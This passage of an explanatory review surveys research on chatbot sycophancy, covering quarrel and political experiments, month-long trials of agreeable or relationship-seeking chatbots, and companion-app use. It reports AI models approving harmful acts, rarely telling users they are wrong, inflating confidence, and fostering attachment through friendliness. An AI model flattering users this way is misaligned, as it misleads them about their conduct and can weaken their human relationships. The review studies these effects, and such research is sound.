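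When replies that took no clear position are included, the models explicitly approved about 25 percent of the time on average, and people 12 percent. People explicitly disapproved 19 percent of the time, while no model did so more than about 7 percent of the time. So chatbots approve more often than strangers on the internet do, but the larger difference is how rarely they tell anyone that they are wrong. Counting every reply also lowers the approval rate for harmful acts. GPT-5's 57 percent is a share of only the 8 percent of its replies that took a clear position, and it explicitly approved in about 4 percent of all its replies. Some of the excluded replies may still encourage the user, since a chatbot that helps with a bad plan without comment has in effect accepted it.

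### Whether newer models do it less

The models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) made the broadest comparison over time in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sending 60 messages about economic and social decisions to 54 models from eight companies. In each message, a user describes a choice and says which way they are leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The share of supporting arguments has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance (p = 0.136). There was no sign of a decline up to the spring of 2026 for decisions of this kind, though results for quarrels may differ.

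Tests on more recent models have raised a problem with how sycophancy is measured. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) covers GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, again using posts whose writers Reddit readers had blamed. Three of its four measures come from ELEPHANT, a set of tests that Cheng and colleagues also developed. They check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids being direct, or accepts the user's framing of the problem. When the researchers rewrote human replies to be more receptive, meaning that they engaged more openly with the poster's point of view, the sycophancy scores rose even though the replies' conclusions hadn't changed.

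A high score on such tests may therefore reflect politeness. A more courteous model could appear more sycophantic than its predecessor even if both blamed the same people. Tests that use pairs of opposing accounts avoid this problem because they compare the model's verdicts. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) uses 1,000 such pairs to compare the chat window ordinary people see with the programming interface researchers usually test.

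### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues based the imagined conflicts in their first two experiments on four posts in which Reddit readers had blamed the poster and GPT-4o had not. In one, an expectant parent tells the family at Christmas about a six-week pregnancy. A sister-in-law who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier finds out and cries for the rest of the holiday. Some participants read a reply saying that the poster had handled it "as cautiously as possible", and others read one that called the announcement insensitive.

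Participants imagined they were the poster and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. They also rated how strongly they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers averaged these three answers into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship.

In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to regard the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to regard them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. People could take part only if they had experienced something very similar to one of four examples, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. The researchers chose mild, ambiguous conflicts partly to avoid distressing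 anyone.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in feeling right | Change in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

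Each figure is the difference between people who received approval and people who received criticism. The effects are smaller when the conflict is real, as one would expect, since people already have opinions about their own quarrels. Researchers often judge the size of such differences by dividing them by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. They usually call the result, *d*, small at 0.2 and medium at 0.5. The published confidence intervals imply a *d* of about 0.6 for feeling right in the live chats and about 0.26 for willingness to repair. The effect on willingness to repair matters more for a relationship, and it is small by this standard, though large for a conversation of eight messages.

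The closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour was the message participants wrote to the imaginary relative or friend. In it, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read approval. Participants gave all their ratings straight after the reply or chat, so the experiments didn't measure whether anyone still felt the same way a week later.

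In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, informal tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. In the earlier birthday party example, this suggests that the words "your sister was selfish" would do more harm than the sympathetic tone around them. The live chats offer a possible reason: the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 percent of its replies, and the critical one did so much more often. This is only a clue, because the two chatbots' instructions differed in so many ways.

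Participants preferred approving replies, rating them 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. In the live chats, they reported 8 percent more trust in the approving chatbot's competence and 9 percent more in its morality. They were also 13 percent more willing to use it again. Few seem to have noticed the slant. After the live chats, 7 percent of people who had talked to the approving chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, about the same as the 8 percent who described the critical one that way.

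### Tappin's objection

In his 2026 essay *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, who has worked on AI and persuasion, accepts these results but disputes what they show about harm. He points out that the experiments compare an approving chatbot with a critical one, not with what people would otherwise have done. They therefore measure the effect of more or less sycophancy, and cannot show that people who take their quarrels to a chatbot end up worse off than if chatbots did not exist.

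Tappin objects that the critical chatbot in the live experiment had instructions to believe the user was in the wrong, and few people have an adviser like that. Tappin also objects that the humans in the prevalence study were mostly anonymous strangers on Reddit, who have no reason to spare anyone's feelings. A person with a quarrel is more likely to turn to a spouse, friend or colleague, who might be more sycophantic than the critical chatbot and possibly more so than the approving one.

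The first complaint is correct, and more follows from it than Tappin says. No readers had voted on the conflicts in the live chats, and Cheng and colleagues had deliberately looked for situations in which either side might have a case. The critical chatbot must therefore have blamed some people who had behaved reasonably. If those people became more willing to apologize, their judgement had not necessarily improved. Participants also rated themselves only after the conversation, so the 1.04-point gap could mean that approval raised their confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both.

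This complaint applies less to the imagined conflicts. Readers had blamed the poster in all four, and the critical replies followed a human commenter's arguments, so the replies resemble what a candid stranger might say.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison, and report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some later experiments, covered in the next section, do include a neutral AI. Cheng and colleagues also fed the live conversations, turn by turn, to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the special instructions. Both models endorsed users' actions at rates close to those of the approving chatbot. The approving condition is therefore a reasonable stand-in for the default style of 2025, but the critical one doesn't resemble any product in use. The experiments show that a developer could change how people see their quarrels by changing how often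 a chatbot takes their side, but they don't show how much harm the existing style does.

The complaint about strangers applies to the 39 percent, since a loyal friend might well approve more often than that. It doesn't affect the tests with paired accounts, which need no human baseline because they show a model contradicting itself. The second experiment also gives some evidence on whether people resist flattery better when it comes from a chatbot. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from another person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the supposed human more, but the label made no significant difference to how much approval affected their view of the conflict.

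That may not hold for friends, because approval had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and most people know that their friends are biased in their favour. If it does hold, a friend who always takes one's side does about as much damage as a chatbot that does the same, and which of them does more harm overall depends on how often each does it.

### Experiments that include people who got no advice

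Political experiments offer a comparison that the quarrel experiments lack. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them, with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control with a version that had no special instructions, was told to validate their views, or was told to question them. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

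Sycophantic chatbots, which researchers had told to agree with users, made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and chatbots told to disagree had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Chatbots in their default style, without special instructions, had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the work.

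The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of validation and information separately. Some chatbots only validated or disagreed, while others also supplied facts. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. This fits the finding that a warm tone made no difference in the quarrels. A chatbot can apparently be pleasant without changing people's minds much, as long as it doesn't leave out the other side.

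Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary chatbot advice with no chat, and their results are the strongest evidence against the claim that a single conversation does harm. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest, how much to give to a stranger, or whether to support a policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then made a final choice straight away. For others, they first talked for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The chatbot had either an ordinary prompt or an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

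The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by the researchers' measures. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and it flattered more than it criticised in all 30 tasks. Even so, it moved people away from their initial leanings. When deciding how much money to give to a stranger, for example, some people lean toward giving a lot and others toward giving little. Averaged over all the tasks, a chat lowered the final choices of people leaning toward the higher option by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning toward the lower option by 0.103, so the two groups ended up 0.216 standard deviations closer together than without a chat.

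Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82 percent wrongly predicted that the chatbot would push the groups apart. The chatbot also improved accuracy on questions with a right answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. The likely explanation is that people learned from the 38 percent of considerations that went against them, because they had been neglecting those.

Sycophancy still removed most of the benefit of the advice, although it left people no worse off on this measure than those who got none. When the chatbot had the extra instruction, 77 percent of its considerations supported the user, and the two groups ended up about as far apart as they would have been without a chat. People also liked this version slightly less than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred approval, but they compared it with condemnation. Both results make sense if people enjoy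 approval up to roughly the level that companies already supply.

These decisions differ from a family quarrel. Nobody's pride depends on how many counting exercises they agree to do for pay, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or ego is involved. The benefit also depends on the chatbot providing useful information that the user has overlooked. It can draw on a lot of information about investing, but its only information about the woman's sister is what the woman has typed.

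Some experiments without a personal stake are not reassuring either. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to discover a hidden rule, with feedback from a default GPT model or from versions that confirmed or challenged their guesses. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the work as evidence that using AI may heighten confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that one is already right.

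### What a chatbot replaces

Having no advice is only one of the alternatives to a chatbot. For a whole population, the effect of chatbots on, say, apologies after a quarrel is

effect = A − (s₁A₁ + s₂A₂ + s₃A₃ + …)

Here A is the share of chatbot users who apologize. Each *s* is the share of chatbot users who would otherwise have done something else, such as phoning a friend, and the matching *A* is the share who would have apologized after doing it.

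The same chatbot replies can raise, lower or leave unchanged the number of people who apologize, depending on what users would have done otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 percent of people apologize after consulting a chatbot, 50 percent after brooding alone, 45 percent after talking to a loyal friend and 65 percent after talking to a candid one. If 60 percent of chatbot users would otherwise have brooded alone, 30 percent would have talked to the loyal friend and 10 percent to the candid one, then 50 percent would have apologized anyway and the chatbot has no effect. If those shares were 10, 30 and 60 percent instead, 57.5 percent would have apologized without the chatbot, so it reduces apologies by 7.5 per 100 users. If everyone would have talked to the loyal friend, the chatbot increases apologies by 5 per 100 users.

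Tappin cites two real experiments with this pattern, on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, but no more accurate than people who searched the internet. The same problem arises in the European Union's AI Act, which prohibits manipulative systems that lead people to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and cause significant harm. Tappin found no guidance in the Act on how to establish what they would otherwise have done.

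Little is known about the actual shares. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they had talked to an AI instead of a person about something serious, so chatbots replace at least some human conversations. The survey doesn't show whether the people they would otherwise have talked to would have been loyal or candid. The shares may also shift as more people use chatbots, since the friend someone might have called could be busy talking to a chatbot too. Tappin suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as having people keep time diaries or observing what they do when they give up the technology for a while.

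## What weeks of use do to attachment, wellbeing and friendships

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers measured people within minutes of a single conversation, but attachment and friendship change more slowly. Since 2025, three research groups have randomly assigned people to different chatbots, or to different ways of using one, and followed them for three or four weeks. All three used general-purpose models rather than companion apps such as Replika, which companies build for friendship, romance or role-play.

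*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines chatbots' agreement with their users. Lujain Ibrahim also led the work on warmth training described earlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a bond with its user. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave people ChatGPT and varied whether they typed or spoke, and what they talked about.

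| | Agreement trial | Bonding trial | ChatGPT trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o |
| People | 1,364 US adults | 2,028 UK adults | 2,539 recruited, 981 analysed |
| Schedule | 12 chats in 3 weeks | 5–10 minutes every weekday for 4 weeks | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days |
| Share who finished | 84% of those with a chatbot | 90% | 39% |

### Three weeks with a chatbot that agrees

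Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies with 3,075 people between January and April 2026. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to agree with users and support their views. A neutral version offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because GPT-4o tends to agree even without instructions, the researchers had it revise each neutral reply to remove any validating language. Some studies added a challenging version that questioned what users said. All versions had the same instructions about tone. The neutral version provides a comparison missing from the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which compared approval with criticism.

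In the early studies, 228 people were asked about a personal problem of their own. They wanted much more emotional support from someone close to them than from an AI (*d* = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (0.64), but they wanted practical advice about equally from both. Another 391 people discussed a problem with either the sycophantic chatbot or the neutral one. They rated the sycophantic one higher for emotional support (0.54) and for recognition of their strengths (0.73), but no higher for information (0.07). The sycophantic chatbot therefore provided more of the kinds of support that people want more from someone close to them than from an AI.

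In a further study, 592 people named someone they would normally have talked to about the problem. After a chat with the sycophantic version, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (*d* = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through (*d* = 0.26). That feeling could mean that their worry was settled, or that they would not go on to call a friend. The researchers recorded people's expectations but did not track whether they later talked to anyone.

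The three-week study added the challenging chatbot and a group with no chatbot. People with a chatbot chose their topics from a list of 16. The researchers built the list around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because uncritical agreement could do the most damage there. The results may therefore overstate the same chatbot's effects over three weeks of ordinary questions.

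Each week, participants rated on a 7-point scale how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family. The preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19). By the end, people in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to ask the chatbot as to ask friends and family.

People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (*d* = 0.20). If one person were picked at random from each group, the person with the sycophantic chatbot would be the less satisfied about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups did not differ in the time they spent with others (−0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so this result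 deserves less confidence than one they had set out to test.

The researchers attribute the drop in social satisfaction to people judging their friends against the chatbot. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41 percent of the drop. That percentage is less certain than the drop itself, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbots but not how understood people felt. Something else could have affected both that feeling and social satisfaction.

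Ibrahim and colleagues also tested, with 1,099 more people, whether these chats made people think worse of whoever they had been discussing. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues had measured something slightly different, how right people felt, but this result is what one would expect if much of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical chatbot.

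In the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot did not change three of the four main outcomes: people's intellectual humility (*d* = 0.01), how well they felt other people understood them (−0.08) and whether they rated themselves above average (0.06). Sycophantic chatbots did inflate self-ratings in the political experiments described earlier, so that effect may depend on the topic or may not last. The three chatbots also did not differ in their effects on emotional wellbeing.

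There is also little sign of harm building up. The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and then held steady. However, people in both groups felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier chats, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one.

How people acted on the advice may matter more than how they felt about it. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people reported stronger intentions to act on it. People often follow through on such intentions. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

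In the last of the five studies, 500 people exchanged three turns with each of three unlabelled versions and picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Conlon and Schwardmann had found that people liked a chatbot slightly less when it was instructed to boost their confidence, but they compared it with an ordinary chatbot, not with one stripped of affirmation.

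These effects were not concentrated among people with few friends, agreeable personalities or unusual trust in AI. This is only weak evidence that a small harm is spread across many ordinary users, because a study needs far more people to detect a difference between subgroups than to detect an effect of this size in the whole sample.

### Setting the dose of relationship-seeking

Kirk and colleagues, most of them at Oxford University or the UK AI Security Institute, studied what they call relationship-seeking, in which a chatbot shows humour and simulated emotion, claims experiences it has not had, discloses things about itself and signals a personal investment in the user. A developer could instruct a chatbot to behave this way, but it is hard to control how strongly it does so through instructions, and users can override them by asking for a different manner.

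The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector *v* is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer (the 31st, in this case):

new activations = old activations + λ*v*

The multiplier λ sets the dose of relationship-seeking behavior. The model becomes strongly relationship-seeking at λ = 1, keeps its default style at λ = 0, and becomes formal and distant at λ = −1.

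To find a suitable *v*, they used almost 16,000 training examples, each with a relationship-seeking reply *r*⁺ and a relationship-avoiding reply *r*⁻ to the same message. Let *h* stand for the model's activations and π(*r* | *h*) for the probability that it gives the reply *r*. The change that the vector makes to a reply's log-probability is

change(*r*) = log [π(*r* | *h* + *dv*) / π(*r* | *h*)]

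where *d* is randomly set to +1 or −1. Training then looks for the *v* that maximises the average of

log σ(*c* × *d* × [change(*r*⁺) − change(*r*⁻)])

Here σ is the same function as in the model of raters' choices, and *c* is a constant that limits how far the model drifts from its original behaviour. A good *v* makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely relative to the other one when it is added (*d* = +1) and less likely when it is subtracted (*d* = −1), so a single vector can push the model in either direction.

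In a preliminary study with 297 people, perceived relationship-seeking rose linearly with the steering dose, with little loss of coherence. The steered model also kept the same manner when simulated users asked it to change, while models given only instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. At the doses used in the trial, most of the steered model's scores on standard tests stayed within 2 to 5 percent of the unsteered model's.

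Sycophancy was an exception. The model's scores on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9 to 88.6 percent across a slightly wider range of doses, from −1.5 to 1.5. Participants with a friendlier chatbot therefore also had a more sycophantic one, and the trial can't separate the effects of friendliness from those of sycophancy.

The trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1), with about 400 people on each. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and randomized whether the model had access to earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again a month later. Most of the results below compare the two positive doses with the two negative ones. They show the difference between a friendly chatbot and a deliberately cold one, which is larger than the difference between either and the default.

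### Liking it less and wanting it more

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may increasingly want the next bet while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for a mild version of this pattern. They measured liking by asking people after each chat to rate how engaging and likeable the AI was, from 0 to 100. They measured wanting through separation distress, which was how sad people said they were each week that their chats had ended.

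In the first session, people rated the friendly models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk by 62 percent, to about 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the friendly models and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so a little more than half of the change came from people finding the cold models more engaging. People didn't find the friendly models more helpful at any stage.

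This result matters for how developers train chatbots, because a rater who compares two replies is in roughly the position of a participant on day one, when friendliness appeals most. A developer who had collected the same people's ratings a month later would have seen less than half the advantage for friendliness.

Separation distress, by contrast, was 6 points higher with the friendly models. It rose in every group, by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster at higher doses. By the end of the month, people with friendly models were also more interested in using AI for companionship in future, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. A single session with a friendly model had no such effect a month later.

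The rising distress may have a less worrying explanation. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose a chatbot they had used every weekday, and people might feel similar distress at the end of an evening class. Kirk and colleagues reply that people in a healthy relationship also come to feel better understood, but in their study that feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster at higher doses. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, the feeling of being understood rose. The two groups of researchers used different models and asked different questions, and nobody has yet explained the difference in results.

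Because people may misreport their feelings, Kirk and colleagues added a test of behaviour. At the end of the study, they told participants that they would shut down the servers, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so anyone who stayed to say goodbye used their own time. Even so, 44 percent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as in the group that had only one session. But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to friendly models than to cold ones, and some may have done so only out of politeness.

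The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down over the month:

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | 45.2% |
| Down | Up | 23.0% |
| Down | Down | 18.1% |
| Up | Down | 13.8% |

They interpret the 23 percent who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of a dependency forming. To express how much the chatbot's manner mattered, they used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

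number needed to harm = 1 / (risk if exposed − risk if not exposed)

For every 23 people who used a friendly model rather than a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The published odds ratio implies rates of roughly 25 percent with friendly models and 21 percent with cold ones. When people who discussed personal matters with a friendly model are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one, the rates were roughly 27 percent and 18 percent, or about one more person in every 11.

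"Harm" is a strong word for this outcome. The classification depends on the direction of each trend and not its steepness, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly counts as harmed. The late jump in distress must also have moved some people into the group. The tests were one-sided, which makes statistical significance easier to reach, and the result for friendly models alone had a p-value of 0.025. A 4-point difference would still affect a great many people if it held across a popular chatbot's users, but estimating how many requires assumptions that can't be drawn from this trial.

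### The most attractive dose

Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at moderate doses of relationship-seeking, around λ = 0.5, and liking and attachment were lower at λ = 1. The preliminary study had found little loss of coherence, so Kirk and colleagues suspect the drop reflects something like the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at a robot that looks almost human. The trial used only five doses, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

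To see where real products fall on this scale, the researchers gave 100 test prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 rate the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking. The ratings rose by 0.95 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model released in 2025 was rated the same as Llama steered at a dose of about 0.28, a little over halfway from unsteered Llama to the dose with the strongest pull.

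If users give moderate friendliness the highest ratings, a developer who follows those ratings will drift toward the level of friendliness at which people also become most attached. The evidence for the trend comes from a single AI grader and one reply per prompt, and it stops in 2025. By then, developers had begun to respond publicly to complaints about sycophancy, and the trend may have levelled off or reversed in newer models.

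### Wellbeing after a month

Kirk and colleagues' participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Friendly and cold models had the same effect on emotional health, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For social health, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10).

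These intervals are narrow, so any average effect on emotional health over the month was probably no more than a quarter of what researchers usually call a small effect. That is good evidence against a quick, general harm from friendliness, and equally against a benefit. The friendly models lifted people's mood by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones right after a chat, but this lift shrank over the month.

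People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Those who discussed personal matters ended up about the same as people who had a single session, while those who discussed politics ended up slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the people who discussed personal matters missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. The study did not randomly assign people to the single session or the month, however, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

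Giving the chatbot a memory had no detectable effect on wellbeing, although participants clearly noticed it.

### People who chose to use ChatGPT more

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants used ChatGPT by text, through a professional-sounding voice or through a more emotionally expressive voice. Some could talk about anything, while others received a daily prompt on either a personal subject, such as what they were most grateful for, or an impersonal one, such as how historical events had shaped technology. These combinations made nine groups of roughly 109 people. At the end, the researchers compared the groups' loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence (needing the chatbot and feeling distressed without it) and problematic use (excessive or compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life).

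The researchers detected no significant effect of any assigned condition on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, regardless of which group they were in.

An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, March 2025), reported that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time chatting. Holding time constant undoes the random assignment. People with the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day on average, and people with text for 4.4, so someone who spent six minutes a day on text was a keen user, while someone who spent six minutes on the expressive voice was an ordinary one. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the voice with differences between keen and ordinary users.

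The null result doesn't rule out small effects. Each mode had about 327 people, and a plain comparison of two groups that size would usually detect a *d* of about 0.22 but often miss a smaller one, including effects like those Ibrahim and colleagues found. The team adjusted for people's starting scores, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The larger worry is that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who left may have reacted differently.

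The conditions may also have differed less in warmth than their names suggest. The text version was ordinary ChatGPT, and by the team's automated count about 47 percent of its messages were empathetic, compared with 43 percent for the expressive voice and 29 percent for the professional one. So the trial did not test a chatbot much warmer than the default, but it does show that a cooler, more businesslike voice did not noticeably improve people's outcomes over the month. Ordinary ChatGPT also reminded people of the value of human relationships most often, in 23 percent of its messages.

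The worse outcomes among heavier users got much of the attention, but they do not show that heavier use caused harm, because nobody was assigned to chat for longer. A break-up in the second week, for example, might lead a woman both to talk to ChatGPT more and to see fewer friends. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start would not account for the break-up, which came later.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper led by OpenAI, shows how hard these correlations are to interpret. People who began the month less sociable tended to use ChatGPT slightly more (*r* = −0.09), and people who used it more tended to become less sociable (*r* = −0.22, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation). But people who began the month less sociable tended to become more sociable, probably because of regression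 to the mean. Someone who scores unusually low once will usually score closer to average the next time.

Phang and colleagues also used automated classifiers to look for signs such as users seeking support or expressing affection in more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. They focused on heavy users of voice mode. Even in that group, most users showed most of these signs rarely or never, while a small number showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most people's behaviour barely changed over time. Among the minority whose behaviour did change, some showed these signs more often and others less often. In a survey of 4,076 users, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend.

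That seems to conflict with Ibrahim and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy affects the median user. But both can be true, because Ibrahim and colleagues told every participant to discuss personal problems 12 times in three weeks, which most ChatGPT users would never do. Their trial shows how heavy use for personal advice would affect an ordinary person. The OpenAI data, from late 2024, suggest that fairly few people were using ChatGPT this way. If so, the harm would be less evenly spread than "median user" implies, at least until more people discuss their private lives with chatbots.

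### Two weeks without AI

Each of these programmes mainly compares one chatbot with another, which can hide an effect that all chatbots share. If a sycophantic assistant and a neutral one both reduced users' time with friends by an hour a week, the two groups would report equal time with friends, which is what Ibrahim and colleagues found. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had one, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, and all the results described above come from comparisons with the neutral chatbot.

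In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people stop using AI assistants, as Tappin had suggested. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to stop for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the one-day group (p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. They were still less lonely than the one-day group two weeks after going back to AI.

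This is some of the best evidence that ordinary chatbot use reduces human contact, but it isn't evidence against a conversational style. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4 percent of participants. Without AI, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to it. A curt chatbot could replace a question to a colleague just as well as a flattering chatbot could. Participants also knew which group they were in, and someone who has given up AI for two weeks may expect to feel more connected and answer accordingly.

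### Common ground, and the limits of a month

Across the three programmes, a chatbot's manner changed people's relationship with the chatbot more readily than it changed the rest of their lives. People felt understood when the chatbot agreed with them, and they were sadder to stop using it when it was friendlier. None of the three groups found that, within a month, a warmer or more agreeable style made people more depressed or led them to spend less time with others. The clearest exception is the slightly lower social satisfaction in the agreement trial.

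Kirk and colleagues found that style affected attachment, while Fang and colleagues found no effect on dependence. Both results could be right, because the steering vector Kirk and colleagues used produced a much wider range of behaviour than the choice of voices in Fang and colleagues' study. If so, the modest adjustments a company might make to an existing product could have less effect than a change from one extreme of style to the other.

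Participants in the trials also spent little time with the chatbots over the month. Those in the ChatGPT trial averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours in total, and those in the bonding trial spent between 100 and 200 minutes in total. Someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour every evening would exceed either total within four days.

The trends can't simply be extended, either. At 1.9 points a week, separation distress would rise by about 100 points in a year, the full length of the scale, so it must level off at some point. It may also fall once the novelty fades or a new model arrives. The people who chatted for weeks gave their last answers as the chats ended, so these trials also don't show how long any of the effects last.

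All three groups paid people to keep chatting. In ordinary life, people can stop using a chatbot they find cloying, or talk late into the night with one they are growing attached to. Random assignment removes that choice to isolate the chatbot's effect, but much of any long-term harm could depend on who chooses to keep using it.

And the researchers heard only from the users. If the woman with the unreliable sister had taken part, they would have learned how satisfied she was with her social life, but not whether her sister had noticed that she no longer called.

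## Companion apps, loneliness and dependence over months

The month-long trials paid people to chat with general-purpose models. Users of companion apps such as Replika or Character.AI choose to install them, and many keep using them for more than a year. If a warm, agreeable style does harm that builds up slowly, that harm should be easiest to find among these users.

Many young people use AI for company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers by the nonprofit Common Sense Media. The survey found that 72 percent had tried an AI companion, 52 percent used one at least a few times a month and 13 percent used one every day. Thirty-one percent said conversations with AI were at least as satisfying as those with human friends.

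Some people use general-purpose chatbots as companions. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Six of them had chosen a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Grok or DeepSeek.

### What companion apps add to the default style

Users of a companion app pick or create a character for the chatbot, with a name and a personality. The character stays much the same from one conversation to the next, remembers things the user has said, and may say that it loves them. Replika subscribers can set theirs to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend.

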